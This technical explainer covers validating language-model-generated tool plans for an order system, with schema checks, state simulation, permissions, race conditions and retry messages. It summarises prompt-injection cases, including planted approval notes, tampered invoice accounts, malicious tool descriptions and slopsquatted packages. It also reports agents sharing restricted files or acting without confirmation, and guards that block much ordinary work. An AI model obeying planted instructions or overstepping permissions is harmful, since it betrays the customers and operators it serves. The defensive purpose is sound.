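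The paper compared five models on 141 plans each, with and without the validator's help. The share of plans that passed every check changed as follows:

| Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.5% | 100% |
| Granite 4 Small | 94.3% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.1% | 17.0% |

The figures for GPT-OSS 120B are odd, because the same model's output fitted Li's restaurant schema every time. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that the tagged format causes much of the trouble. The most frequent errors across the models were unequal tag counts, unknown agents and broken numbering. A JSON list of steps would rule out unequal tag counts and make numbering unnecessary.

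*SPIN* also reports that its full system executed 623 tasks instead of 1,061 and raised the share of tasks accomplished from 63.8% to 70.6%. How much the validator contributed is unclear, because the system also stops a plan early when two further language-model components, a simulator and a critic, indicate that it can already answer the question.

Checking agent names against a list leaves the rest of the step unchecked. In one of the paper's examples for the critic, a user asks about equipment at the MAIN site, and the plan lists the equipment at "SiteX". The plan meets all the validator's rules because the tags are in order and the agent exists. The validator cannot look up the site because the plan names it in an ordinary English sentence. LEEDS2 would also pass if the order system let the generator describe each step in prose.

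### Typed steps, without repair

PlanCompiler can check more because its registry has types. It holds 25 building blocks and five types, among them a file path, a table of data and an open database connection. After checking that every block exists, the validator checks that

- every connection joins two blocks in the plan;
- the output type of each block equals the input type of the next;
- the connections form no cycle;
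- no block is left unconnected;
- every block after the first has exactly one input;
- all required parameters are present.

A rejected plan counts as a failure, with no second attempt.

Harikumar tested PlanCompiler on 300 data-processing tasks, with GPT-4o-mini writing the plans. A task counted as solved only if three separate runs all succeeded. It solved 278 tasks (92.7%). GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote Python code directly, solved 202 and 187.

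The comparison favours PlanCompiler because Harikumar designed the tasks around its library. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures came from giving a column a name such as `total` or `frequency` when the test required `count`, the name that PlanCompiler's counting block always writes. If those answers had counted as correct, GPT-4.1 would have reached roughly 82%, still about ten points behind PlanCompiler, which used a smaller and cheaper model.

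All nine tasks that the validator rejected failed the type check. In seven of them, the plan wrote data to a database, which returns an open connection, and then added a block that opens a database from a file path. The other two passed the connection to a block that needs a table. A retry message could describe either fault in one line. If one retry had fixed all nine, the total would have been 287, but Harikumar leaves a repair loop to future work. The results also provide little evidence about the checks for cycles and unconnected blocks, because Harikumar's filter had already repaired faulty connection lists.

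Two of PlanCompiler's design choices would cause trouble elsewhere. It identifies each step by its block's name, so a plan can use each block only once, but order 5521 needs two reservations. The registry also has a wildcard type, `ANY`, which its logging block accepts and returns. The rule compares the types of neighbouring steps only, so a logging block placed between a database connection and a block that needs a table would hide the mismatch. A stricter checker would carry the real type through the logging block.

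### Variables that exist only in one branch

*SPA* allows plans with conditions and loops, so checking the order of the steps is no longer enough to validate references. Suppose a plan reserves units at YORK only if LEEDS runs short, and stores the result as `r2`. A later step outside that branch uses `r2`. A check on order alone would accept the reference because the step that defines `r2` comes earlier, but if LEEDS has enough stock, `r2` is never created.

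The validator in *SPA* tracks each variable's scope, the part of the plan where it exists. A name created inside a branch or loop stops existing when that branch or loop ends. No path through the plan may define the same variable twice. A plan can use results from earlier queries only through a `retrieve` step, and if it refers to a stored result that doesn't exist, the validator stops it before any tool runs. These rules make every data flow visible in the text of the plan, which the security checks rely on.

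Processing stops if a query fails any of these checks. The planner gets only one attempt and never receives the error, to keep attackers from using repeated planning as a channel. *SPIN* takes the opposite approach, partly because it assumes no attacker.

The paper measures the whole design on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads. With the security labels off, about 81% of runs reached execution. The scope check and every other fault in the plan's form therefore stopped at most 19%. (Faults in a tool's arguments come to light only during execution.)

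### Names in the schema, or looked up afterwards

An engineer can also put the permitted names into the schema as a fixed list. With constrained decoding, the generator then cannot write `allocate_stock`. This works well for the order system's three actions and two sites, but not for a catalogue of 40,000 items, which is far above OpenAI's limit on listed values.

A list of names in the schema is also a copy of the registry, so it can go out of date. If the company closes YORK at noon, a plan written under the morning's schema can still name it. The list reduces the number of rejections, but the validator still has to look up each name.

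Enforcement can also hide a misunderstanding, as with "thirty" in the quantity field. A generator that would have written LEEDS2 must instead write LEEDS or YORK, and either name passes the lookup. Adding a permitted value such as `"NO_MATCH"`, which the validator always rejects, lets the generator signal the problem.

If the schema doesn't list the allowed names, the prompt still has to tell the model what they are. PlanCompiler puts every entry's name, description, types and required parameters into the prompt. On the shortest tasks, its input averaged 3,190 tokens, compared with 301 for GPT-4.1, which received little more than the task. Harikumar points out that the input grows with the registry, and suggests finding the relevant domain first and showing the model only that domain's blocks.

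*SPA* tested a planner that is given no real tool names. In its "abstract" mode, a model invents the tools that the request seems to need, and a later stage matches them to installed tools by similarity of meaning. About 75% of runs failed at the matching stage. With the security labels off and no attack, the system completed 14.1% of tasks, compared with 53.0% when the planner had the real catalogue. Hiding the catalogue protects the planner from malicious tool descriptions, but few order desks would accept such a large drop in completed tasks.

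For the order system, a mixed arrangement makes sense. Actions and sites go into the schema, since they are few and rarely change. Item codes stay out of the schema, and the prompt shows only the items in the current order. The validator looks up all of them.

### Existence is not permission

Not every plan may use `issue_refund`, even though it is in the registry. For example, the company may want staff to approve refunds when the generator is answering a customer in a chat window. The entry's `allowed_for` field lists who may call the action, and the validator compares it with the identity behind the request. The validator has to get that identity from the login session, because if it used a field in the plan, the generator could write `"role": "manager"` and pass.

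Permission can also depend on where an argument came from. *SPA* gives the example of an agent that plans to pay an invoice, as the user wanted, but an attacker has changed the account number on it. The payment tool exists, and the account number has the right format. To catch this, *SPA* labels every value by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and each tool has a policy that sets the most confidential data it may receive and the least trustworthy data it may act on. A value computed from several others takes the lowest trust among them, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

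When there was no attack, turning the labels on cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because ordinary work often involves acting on outside information, such as paying the amount on an invoice. Successful attacks fell only from 0.4% to zero over 949 attempts, because planning before reading any outside content had already stopped nearly all of them. The paper describes its attack as a weak test of the delayed kind, in which planted data stays in memory until a later query uses it. For the order system, a narrower rule might be enough, such as accepting refund accounts only from the original payment record.

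### Who can add to the registry

Looking up a name in a registry is a reliable check only if someone controls what gets registered. Programmers install shared code by name from public collections such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can register an unclaimed name. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and anyone could then register those names. In Harikumar's tests, roughly 12% of GPT-4.1's failures came from importing modules that did not exist or calling real ones incorrectly.

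At first, an invented package name only causes an error. But if a model gives the same invented name to many users, an attacker can register it and upload malicious code, which security researchers call *slopsquatting*. A validator that only checks whether the package exists on PyPI would then accept a plan it had rejected before the upload, even though the package is malicious.

The remedy is a registry that outsiders cannot write to. A company can keep its own list of approved packages, each with a fixed version and a digest of its contents, and reject everything else, including good packages that nobody has reviewed yet. PlanCompiler works this way. Its blocks are files on the operator's disk, and the model can only select among them. LEEDS2 would be a more serious problem if outside suppliers could add sites through a web form, because the name might then refer to a stranger's warehouse.

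Tool descriptions need the same care as names. The prompt usually contains them, and *SPA* counts malicious descriptions among its threats because they can steer the planner towards a compromised tool before any tool has run. *SPA* treats the policies and the link between each tool's name and its code as trusted settings that the operator maintains, and an error in either can let an unsafe plan through.

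The generator should not write the registry either. *NL2Plan* deliberately lets the language model write it, because the system aims to plan from a few sentences of English. GPT-4 defines the types, actions and preconditions, and a conventional planner then searches for a plan that is provably correct under those definitions. A validator checks for undefined terms and unknown types, but after eight error messages the system accepts the flawed action anyway. NL2Plan solved 10 of 15 test tasks, compared with 2 for the language model alone. In two of the five failures it reported finding no plan, and in the other three it returned a plan that was wrong, even though the planner had proved it correct under GPT-4's definitions.

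### When a second model judges the arguments

Some arguments can't be checked against a list. If the order system had a `delivery_note` field for full instructions to the driver, "same as last time" would be a valid string but useless to a new driver. In Gecko, Zhang and colleagues use a second language model for cases like this. After a call passes the fixed rules, the second model uses the tool's description to check whether each value makes sense.

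With GPT-4o as the judge, Gecko caught 71% of such errors. It caught 69% with GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, and 63% with Qwen-2.5-7B. None of the three judges rejected a correct argument in the test. The judge is instructed to treat an argument as valid whenever it is uncertain, which helps to explain this pattern. The rule avoids false rejections but allows more false acceptances.

Gecko can accept a call when its judge is uncertain because the call goes to a simulated tool, and a later stage checks whether the whole attempt achieved the task. Removing argument checking altogether, including the fixed rules, lowered GPT-4o's success rate on one set of multi-step tasks only from 72.0% to 70.5%. The order system has no simulation between the validator and the warehouse, so if the judge is uncertain about a refund or a shipment, it should refer the plan to a person. Accepting may be reasonable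 for a reservation, since staff can release it later.

The judge is also a poor substitute for a lookup. Given only a description such as "site: the warehouse that holds the stock", it would accept LEEDS2, because nothing in the description rules that name out and the judge is instructed to accept when in doubt.

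## Checking each step against a snapshot of the state

The original plan for order 5521, with both reservations at LEEDS, passes every check described so far. To find the shortage, the validator has to work out what the stock would be after each step. It does this by simulation:

1. Copy the snapshot.
2. Test the first step's preconditions against the copy. If one is false, reject the plan and record the step and the precondition.
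3. Apply the step's effects to the copy.
4. Do the same for each later step.
5. After the last step, test whether the goal is true in the copy.

For the original plan, the simulation stops at the second step:

| Step | Test | Free at LEEDS afterwards | Free at YORK afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot 418 | | 40 | 30 |
| `s1`: reserve 30 at LEEDS | 40 ≥ 30, passes | 10 | 30 |
| `s2`: reserve 20 at LEEDS | 10 ≥ 20, fails | | |

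Both steps would have passed if they had been checked against the original snapshot. When the generator moves `s2` to YORK, the test becomes 30 ≥ 20 and passes, and each site has 10 free units left. The plan has set aside 50 units, so the shipment's precondition holds, and the goal "order 5521 shipped in full" is true at the end.

The simulation depends on complete lists of effects. The registry entry for `reserve_stock` in the previous section gives only one, the fall in free stock. With that entry, the copy would never show units set aside for the order, and the validator would reject every shipment. The entry needs a second effect that raises the number of units set aside. A missing effect can also make the validator accept a plan it should reject. If the entry left out the fall in free stock, the original plan would pass.

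The validator also has to simulate the steps in the order they will run. If the execution software can run two steps in either order, or at once, a plan that works in one order can fail in another. The order system avoids this by running steps one at a time in the sequence listed.

### VAL and the planning tradition

The method comes from automated planning, a branch of AI that predates language models by decades. Its best-known validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox described in 2004. VAL reads the action definitions, a problem file with the starting state and the goal, and a plan. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) explains that VAL tries to execute the plan action by action and then compares the final state with the goal.

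*Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) notes that checking a plan this way often takes much less computation than finding one. A validator follows only the sequence it receives, while a planner may have to search through many. *PDDL2.1* (2011), which defines a version of the planning language with durations, explains that simulation is enough to check ordinary plans because they are finite. Validation gets harder when quantities change continuously, as when a tank fills while other actions drain it. The order system doesn't have this problem because stock moves in whole units at definite moments.

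VAL itself appears to be reliable. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) describes a second validator whose algorithm has been mathematically proven to match the definition of a valid plan. The two validators gave the same verdict on every test. The proven one was slower but never took more than a second. But the proof didn't cover its parser, so a parsing mistake could still produce a wrong verdict.

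Mistakes in the action definitions are a bigger worry, because VAL doesn't check them. *SCOPE* (2026), a planning system for open-ended environments, runs each plan through a VAL-style validator and then a simulator, and uses both results to revise the plan and the definitions. An order desk could do something similar by replaying last month's completed orders through the validator and looking for steps it wrongly rejects.

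Changing the names in a planning problem affects the model that writes the plan, though not the simulator that checks it. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* replaced the names of facts in a block-stacking puzzle with uninformative symbols and left the rules unchanged. The model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, mostly because it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions failed. A registry that calls its actions `op_17` and `op_18` would work just as well for the validator but would probably cause more rejections.

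### What belongs in a snapshot

A snapshot should contain every fact that a precondition or the goal refers to, and it doesn't need the rest of the company's database. For order 5521, these facts include the free units at both sites, the quantity ordered, the payment, and any earlier shipment or refund. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, draws the same boundary for spending limits and similar policies, where the relevant state is whatever a policy check may read, however the company stores it.

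The revision should cover the same facts. If it changed with every database edit, a new telephone number for an unrelated customer would make all stored verdicts out of date. If it covered only the stock table, refunding the order would not change it.

All the facts in the snapshot must also come from the same moment. Suppose the validator reads 40 units at LEEDS, staff then transfer 20 of them to YORK, and the validator reads 50 units at YORK. The snapshot now shows 90 units, although the company has 70. Most databases can prevent this by serving several reads from a single consistent view.

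The snapshot also includes the current time. If the company allows refunds for 30 days, the date has to come from a clock that the company controls. Peng requires this for spending limits over a rolling period, along with a new clock reading if a delayed request is checked again.

### Who may write to it

Only software that reads the company's own records should write to the snapshot. Text from the generator or a tool should not count as evidence, even when it states a relevant fact. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop's AI assistant handling an exchange after an attacker has planted a note in a tool's output claiming that the customer has already approved. Without protection, the assistant bills the price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer. LeanGuard, the paper's program, blocks the call because the trusted records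 contain no confirmation and the card isn't on the customer's account.

The model's account of the state can be wrong even without an attacker. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, points out that an agent's context only grows. A stock figure the model read ten minutes ago stays in its context after the stock has changed, and unless something prompts the model to read it again, it may keep planning with the old number.

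In the order system, therefore, a supplier's email about 500 new units at YORK doesn't change the snapshot until the warehouse books the delivery. Database fields can be unreliable too. If customers can write in an order's notes, no precondition should use those notes as evidence of payment.

LeanGuard ties a customer's confirmation to the exact action, its arguments, the revision and the details shown on screen, and accepts it only once. A customer who approves a refund of 40 pounds has therefore not approved one of 400, or a second one of 40. Someone or something still has to turn the conversation into a record of the confirmation. In the paper's experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the payment limit the customer had set.

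### Violations that only the state reveals

The generator cannot follow some rules because they depend on facts it never sees. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is a headcount plan that the personnel department has put there temporarily and that only personnel staff and managers may read. Neither the file's name nor the tool's output indicates this restriction, so the assistant shares all three files.

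Wu and Gong built 60 risky tasks of this kind, along with 60 safe ones, and ran them on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. People then reviewed all 600 transcripts. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the risky tasks and in 2 to 8 of the safe ones. The prompt told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which Wu and Gong acknowledge probably raised the figures.

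Adding the general rules to the prompt cut the violation rate in the risky tasks from 95.3% to 40.7%. The effect depended heavily on the model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still breaking the policy in 25% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. Even when given a rule that restricts some documents to personnel staff, a model may be unable to identify those documents.

The paper's remedy, Sentinel, works much like the order validator's simulation. It keeps a graph of people, documents and projects, with facts such as who has left the company. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies the resulting changes to a temporary copy of the graph and checks the copy against seven rules. The copy stores only the changes, so a check takes less than a millisecond on a graph of about 100 nodes.

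One case resembles the two reservations at LEEDS. The user has the agent read a document meant for partners and a confidential financial report, then asks it to email a summary of both to an outside partner. Sentinel allows and records both reads, but blocks the email because it could carry the report's contents.

Sentinel judged 93.0% of the transcripts correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that only searched the visible text for items such as sums of money or the word "salary". Sentinel caught 88% of the violations and the filter 40%. The comparison favours Sentinel, because Wu and Gong deliberately kept the filter simple and gave Sentinel every fact that its rules needed. On the other hand, the scoring counted requests for clarification as misses, and these made up at least ten of Sentinel's 37 misses.

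Few companies have such complete records, so Wu and Gong also removed people and documents from the graph at random. The share of violations caught fell from 100% to 86.8% when a tenth of the entries were missing and to 51.6% when half were missing. Deleting only the labels for how widely each entry may circulate cut the share to 40.0%. The figures don't separate missed violations that Sentinel would have allowed outright from those that would have ended in a question to the user, a difference that matters a great deal for an action such as a refund.

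### How LeanGuard admits a call

LeanGuard denies a tool call if facts needed to evaluate the call are missing. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a language that can also check mathematical proofs. Before each call, an adapter written for the application takes a snapshot of the records, validates the arguments and derives the facts the rules need. The snapshot's revision is a digest, a short code computed from the part of the state that permission depends on.

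A *permit* makes a type of action possible, a *requirement* adds a condition, and a *forbid* rules an action out. LeanGuard then decides as follows:

```text
allow = at least one applicable permit holds
        AND every applicable requirement holds
        AND no applicable forbid holds
        AND every relevant rule ran without an error
```

LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error rather than as "false". Suppose the order system forbids refunds for orders under fraud review, and the fraud service is down. LeanGuard would deny the refund, whereas a program that treated the missing record as proof that there was no review would issue it.

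Rules can also refer to earlier events. For instance, an agent may have to look up a flight before cancelling it, or may be allowed to change an order only once. A snapshot of current stock and payments doesn't record these events, so LeanGuard also keeps a journal of past calls and their outcomes. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the program's decision matches the formal meaning of the policy for every possible history.

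The journal also protects against repeated actions. LeanGuard writes a *dispatch reservation* into it before the tool runs and adds the outcome afterwards as success, failure or unknown. Suppose `issue_refund` times out after the bank has paid. The order record may still show no refund, so a validator that reads only this record would accept a second one. LeanGuard counts the first refund as used from the moment of dispatch, and if the outcome stays unknown, the system does not retry automatically.

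LeanGuard checks each call against the state just before that call. It therefore doesn't need to simulate the effects of earlier steps, but it also can't check later steps in advance. With the original plan for order 5521, a guard of this type would let the first reservation run and then deny the second, so the order system still needs the simulation.

### What LeanGuard stopped

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Five Qwen models attempted 278 tasks, once with a bare denial after each blocked call and once with an explanation. Across these runs, LeanGuard blocked 1,702 calls, and none of them executed.

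| Fault | Calls | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization | 572 | changing an order without the customer's confirmation |
| Invalid invocation | 551 | calling a tool that belongs to the customer's own telephone |
| Missing earlier event | 411 | acting before identifying the customer |
| Prohibition | 313 | cancelling a ticket that the airline's rules protect |
| Conflict with the current state | 157 | returning an item that has not been delivered |

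The rows add up to more than 1,702 because a call can break several rules. LeanGuard also stopped 72 calls because of faults in its own adapter, all involving the precision of prices. Another 164 calls, which the table lists under missing earlier events, broke only rules that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the benchmark's.

The table's low count for checks on the current state understates how often the snapshot is used, because several other rows also rely on it, for example to see who owns an order. The counts also include repeated attempts at the same blocked action. The runs without a guard, where the paper replayed the agents' calls through the rules afterwards, are a better guide to harm. None of the 312 invalid invocations changed anything, presumably because the tools themselves refused them, but 14 of the 36 calls that conflicted with the current state did. Of the 33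 harmful calls in total, 17 lacked a required earlier event and 3 broke a prohibition; one call had two faults. The replay could not check whether customers had given consent, so the true total may be higher.

Denying calls for lack of facts or authority also stops ordinary tasks from being completed, as a second benchmark shows more clearly. On DTap, a collection of simulated attacks on agents, LeanGuard ran with permission to read but not to write. The success rate of the most direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. About half of the lost tasks were medical ones, where the guard had blocked the patient's registration at the start. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely required a write, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

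The paper states the limits of its proof, which assumes that the adapter reports the state faithfully and that every important call goes through LeanGuard. A language model drafted the policies and people corrected them. If a rule was misunderstood or left out, sound evaluation doesn't fix the error. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from telling a customer something false. In customer service and travel, 30.2% of attacks that relied on the reply alone still succeeded. All the tested models came from one family, and the customers were simulated. The paper also studies what happens after a rejection, by comparing denials with and without explanations and by searching for automatic repairs.

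### When the state changes after the check

A correct verdict can become outdated before the plan runs. If another sale takes 15 units after the validator accepts the corrected plan, revision 419 shows only 25 units at LEEDS, and the first step fails. The original plan would also fail at that step, one step earlier than before.

Security researchers call this gap *time of check to time of use*. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) published the first study of it in language-model agents, *Mind the Gap*. They took 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, each with at least two tool calls, and judged that 56 allowed something to change between a check and the action that relied on it. Their most effective countermeasure combined the check and the action into one call, so the model did not stop to think between them. This cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.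 Rewriting the user's request to discourage check-then-act sequences only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

A gap of 0.08 seconds is still long for a busy database, which can process many sales in that time. Websites have the same problem at a smaller scale. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that choose a button on a web page but click something else because the page changes before the click. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this fault was common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents.

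Two plans can also invalidate each other without touching the same record. Peng describes a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Both checks run while the total is still 9, so both transfers are allowed and the team ends the day at 11. Human approval lengthens the gap between check and execution to minutes or hours, so a manager may approve a transfer based on an old snapshot after other spending has used up the limit.

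### Rechecking, revisions, locks and reservations

There are several ways to close the gap, and Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared most of them on a real PostgreSQL database. They defined 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and had a second program change the data just before each write. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless. Each remedy faced the same 3,520 scripted decisions:

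| Remedy | Unsafe writes | Safe actions blocked | Safe completions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Recheck, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Match one revision for the whole system | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Match the revision of the affected record | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Test the precondition inside the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
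| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
| Lock the record | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

Rechecking just before the write did not help here because the second program always changed the data between the recheck and the write. When changes arrived at random times, the same recheck let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, even with 16 programs changing the data. It may therefore be good enough for a low-value action, but an attacker who can choose when to change the data will defeat it.

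Requiring revisions to match is safe but can reject plans that would still work. If a sale of five units left 35 at LEEDS, the corrected plan would still work, but a system that required revision 418 would reject it. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) proposes rechecking the plan when the revision changes. In its example, an agent plans a refund of 80. The plan remains valid if someone changes the agent's limit to 90, but the system blocks the refund if the limit drops to 50.

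The software has to store the revision itself. Zheng and colleagues also tried having the language model write the expected revision into its proposal. This version let through 4.9% unsafe writes across three small models, and 14.7% with Phi-4-mini, which gave the wrong revision in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new state.

Putting the precondition inside the write avoids both problems. For the corrected plan, the execution software could send the database this:

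```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE stock SET free = free - 30
  WHERE item = 'A17' AND site = 'LEEDS' AND free >= 30;
UPDATE stock SET free = free - 20
  WHERE item = 'A17' AND site = 'YORK' AND free >= 20;
COMMIT;
```

The database tests each condition and changes the stock as one operation, so no sale can happen in between. At revision 419, the first statement finds 25 free units and changes nothing. The software must check for this and roll back the whole transaction, which also undoes any reservation at YORK.

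The guard protects only the facts that its condition mentions. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions left out, and the guard let all five through. In one, another program began to use a file just before the agent deleted it. The new use was recorded in a separate table, so the file's revision stayed the same. Adding a check for such uses to the write helped when the other program had finished, but failed in all 100 trials in which the two programs overlapped. Requiring both programs to lock the file's record first made the check work every time and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

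The same could happen if a customer cancels order 5521 while the plan is running, because the cancellation doesn't touch the stock table. The shipment step therefore needs its own condition that the order is still open, and the cancellation software has to lock the same order record. Permissions held in another system are harder to protect. In the experiment, when permission was checked in a separate service before writing, 9.1% of the writes were unsafe because somebody had revoked the permission between the check and the write.

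Locks do well in the table partly because competing changes had to wait until the agent had finished. That is fine when the lock lasts half a millisecond, but a language model may take many seconds to respond. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) nevertheless recommends locking before the agent reads if wasting a model call is worse than making others wait. In the order system, waiting is probably worse, since nobody else could sell A17 while the generator writes its plan. A single lock over the whole system would be worse still because, as Peng points out, one transfer waiting for approval would hold up unrelated work.

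A temporary reservation works better when the wait is long. If a manager has to approve order 5521, the system can set aside 30 units at LEEDS and 20 at YORK for, say, an hour, while the rest of the stock stays on sale. The hold needs an expiry time, or forgotten approvals will keep more and more stock off sale. Without a hold, the system has to check the plan again when the approval arrives.

The simulation is still necessary, because rolling back the transaction undoes the two reservations but doesn't recall a van or refund a payment. The order system should simulate the whole plan first, make both reservations in one transaction, and book the shipment only after the database has confirmed them.

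## Sorting rejections and writing the retry message

The simulation has rejected the first plan for order 5521 at step `s2`. The validator gives each fault a *rejection category*, a fixed label that the rest of the software uses to choose what to do next. Returning the plan to the generator with a note of the fault would work for the shortage at LEEDS, but the generator can't refresh an old snapshot or approve a refund, so a retry for either of those faults would waste a call.

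### Seven categories and their remedies

| Category | What went wrong with order 5521 | Who can fix it | Ask the generator again? | Sample message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `malformed_plan` | `s1` has the quantity "thirty" | generator | yes | `s1`: `qty` must be a whole number, but the plan has the text "thirty". |
| `unknown_name` | `s2` names the site LEEDS2 | generator | yes | `s2`: LEEDS2 is not a registered site. |
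| `wrong_order` | the shipment comes before the reservations | generator | yes | `s1` ships the order before any step reserves stock for it. |
| `precondition_failed` | `s2` needs 20 units at LEEDS, which has 10 left | generator | yes, for different steps | `s2` needs 20 free units at LEEDS. After `s1`, 10 are free. |
| `snapshot_unusable` | a sale changed the stock after revision 418 | order software | no, check the same plan again first | Revision 419 has replaced 418. |
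| `customer_decision` | the two sites hold only 45 units between them | customer | only after the answer | We have 45 of your 50 units. Shall we send them now or wait? |
| `not_permitted` | the plan refunds the order from a chat window | staff | no | The refund for order 5521 needs approval. |

The generator receives the messages in the first four rows. The other three go to the system's log, the customer and the staff.

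A rejection's category depends on how it can be fixed, not on which check failed. `allocate_stock` and LEEDS2 fail different lookups, but they share a category because the generator has to choose another name in both cases. A failed stock test can fall into either of two categories. If YORK has 30 units, the generator can solve the shortage by itself. If YORK has 5, the company has only 45 units in total, so someone has to ask the customer.

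The validator can tell these two cases apart by adding up the free units at both sites and comparing the total with the 50 ordered. Few preconditions have such a simple test, and without one the validator would have to search for a valid plan, as a planner does. Recognising `wrong_order` is easier. If a later step would make the failed precondition true, the steps are probably in the wrong order.

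Letting the generator decide when to give up is risky. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 planning tasks, ten of them impossible, and told the models how to declare a task unsolvable. They did so in only 32 of 360 runs on the impossible tasks (8.9%), and wrongly gave up once in 1,440 runs on the solvable ones. All four were older models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, which do not reason at length before answering, so current models may do better. A generator like these would probably keep rewriting a plan that needs 50 units when the company has 45, until the validator or a retry limit stopped it.

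The labels should stay the same even when the team improves the wording of the messages, because other software counts the labels and uses them to route plans. For instance, a jump in `unknown_name` rejections on the day of a registry update suggests that the generator's prompt still lists the old names.

### Getting the message to the model

Software between the validator and the model can lose a message. The Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting models to tools, has two kinds of error. The client program catches a *protocol error* itself, but passes a *tool execution error* on to the model. The specification used to list "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, so developers could reasonably report the same fault either way.

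The Model Context Protocol proposal SEP-1303 gives the example of a flight-booking tool. The tool's schema can enforce the format of the departure date but can't require that the date be in the future. If a user mentions only a day and a month, the model may fill in a year that has already passed. When the tool reports the past date as a protocol error, the model never receives the reason for the rejection. According to the proposal, the code editor Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 and repeated the same call three times.

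SEP-1303 classifies every failed argument check as a tool execution error instead of a protocol error. It doesn't change the format of either kind of error, so existing clients keep working. The proposal has Final status, but its page is a historical record, and developers should follow the current specification where the two differ. SEP-1303 predicts that models will complete more tasks but offers no measurements. The prediction is plausible, since a model that doesn't know why a date was rejected can only guess at a better one.

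In the order system, the date check would belong to the semantic pass, because a date that is valid today will fail next month. The proposal therefore sends some faults from both passes to the model. However, it covers only faults in arguments, not invented tool names such as `allocate_stock`. The order system should send those to the generator too, since the remedy is the same as for LEEDS2.

### What the message contains

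A retry message has six parts: the rejection category, the location of the fault, the observed value, the expected value, the rejected plan, and an instruction to leave the correct parts unchanged.

The retry message has to give the exact place of the error, because "the reservation at LEEDS" would fit both `s1` and `s2`, and models often miss this kind of ambiguity. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on screenshots from a bomb-defusal game. On average, the models detected the problem in 68.4% of cases when a question or instruction referred to something that wasn't in the picture, but in only 7.3% when it fitted several things in the picture. Reading a plan is a different task from reading a screenshot, so this evidence is indirect, but writing `s2` takes no extra effort.

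The observed value in the retry message has to come from the simulation's copy of the state at the moment of failure. Snapshot 418 shows 40 free units at LEEDS, but `s2` needs only 20, so a message reporting 40 would make the rejection look like a mistake. The message should report the 10 units left after `s1`.

A validator's raw output may need translation. In the test environment of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, an agent that names the unknown object `b4` gets a clear reply that the task has no such object, along with the name of the tool that lists the real ones. An agent that tries to switch off a busy server gets "Relationship 'satisfy' should hold for ((load, s2_eu)[=1], =, 0)", which means that the server `s2_eu` still has one unit of work and must have none. The output contains both values, but a retry message should explain them in plain words.

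A fixed template is enough for the translation. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tried an agent that used a second model call to turn each error about an unknown name or a wrong argument into a short lesson. This agent never completed more tasks than the plain agent. The test provides little evidence about whether lessons on failed preconditions would help, because a failed precondition ended the run.

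The expected value should be a condition, such as "at least 20 free units at the site that `s2` names", rather than a command, such as "Use YORK". If a sale emptied YORK before the retry, the condition would still be correct but the command would be bad advice. The validator could also list the sites that would have passed, but this would show stock levels to the generator and perhaps to its user.

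The retry message should include the rejected plan because the generator may start the retry in a new conversation. The validator should send the version it checked, with any repairs, so that the steps and fields it refers to match those in the plan. If the text didn't parse, the message must include the original text instead.

The last part of the retry message tells the generator to leave correct parts alone, an instruction SPIN also gives its planner. Without it, the generator might change the order number in `s3` while correcting `s2`. "Keep everything that the correction does not affect" is better wording than "change only `s2`", which would be too strict. If YORK had just 10 units, the obvious solution would be to take 40 units from LEEDS and 10 from YORK, which also changes `s1`, even though `s1` passed its own test.

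### Patching a field instead of rewriting the plan

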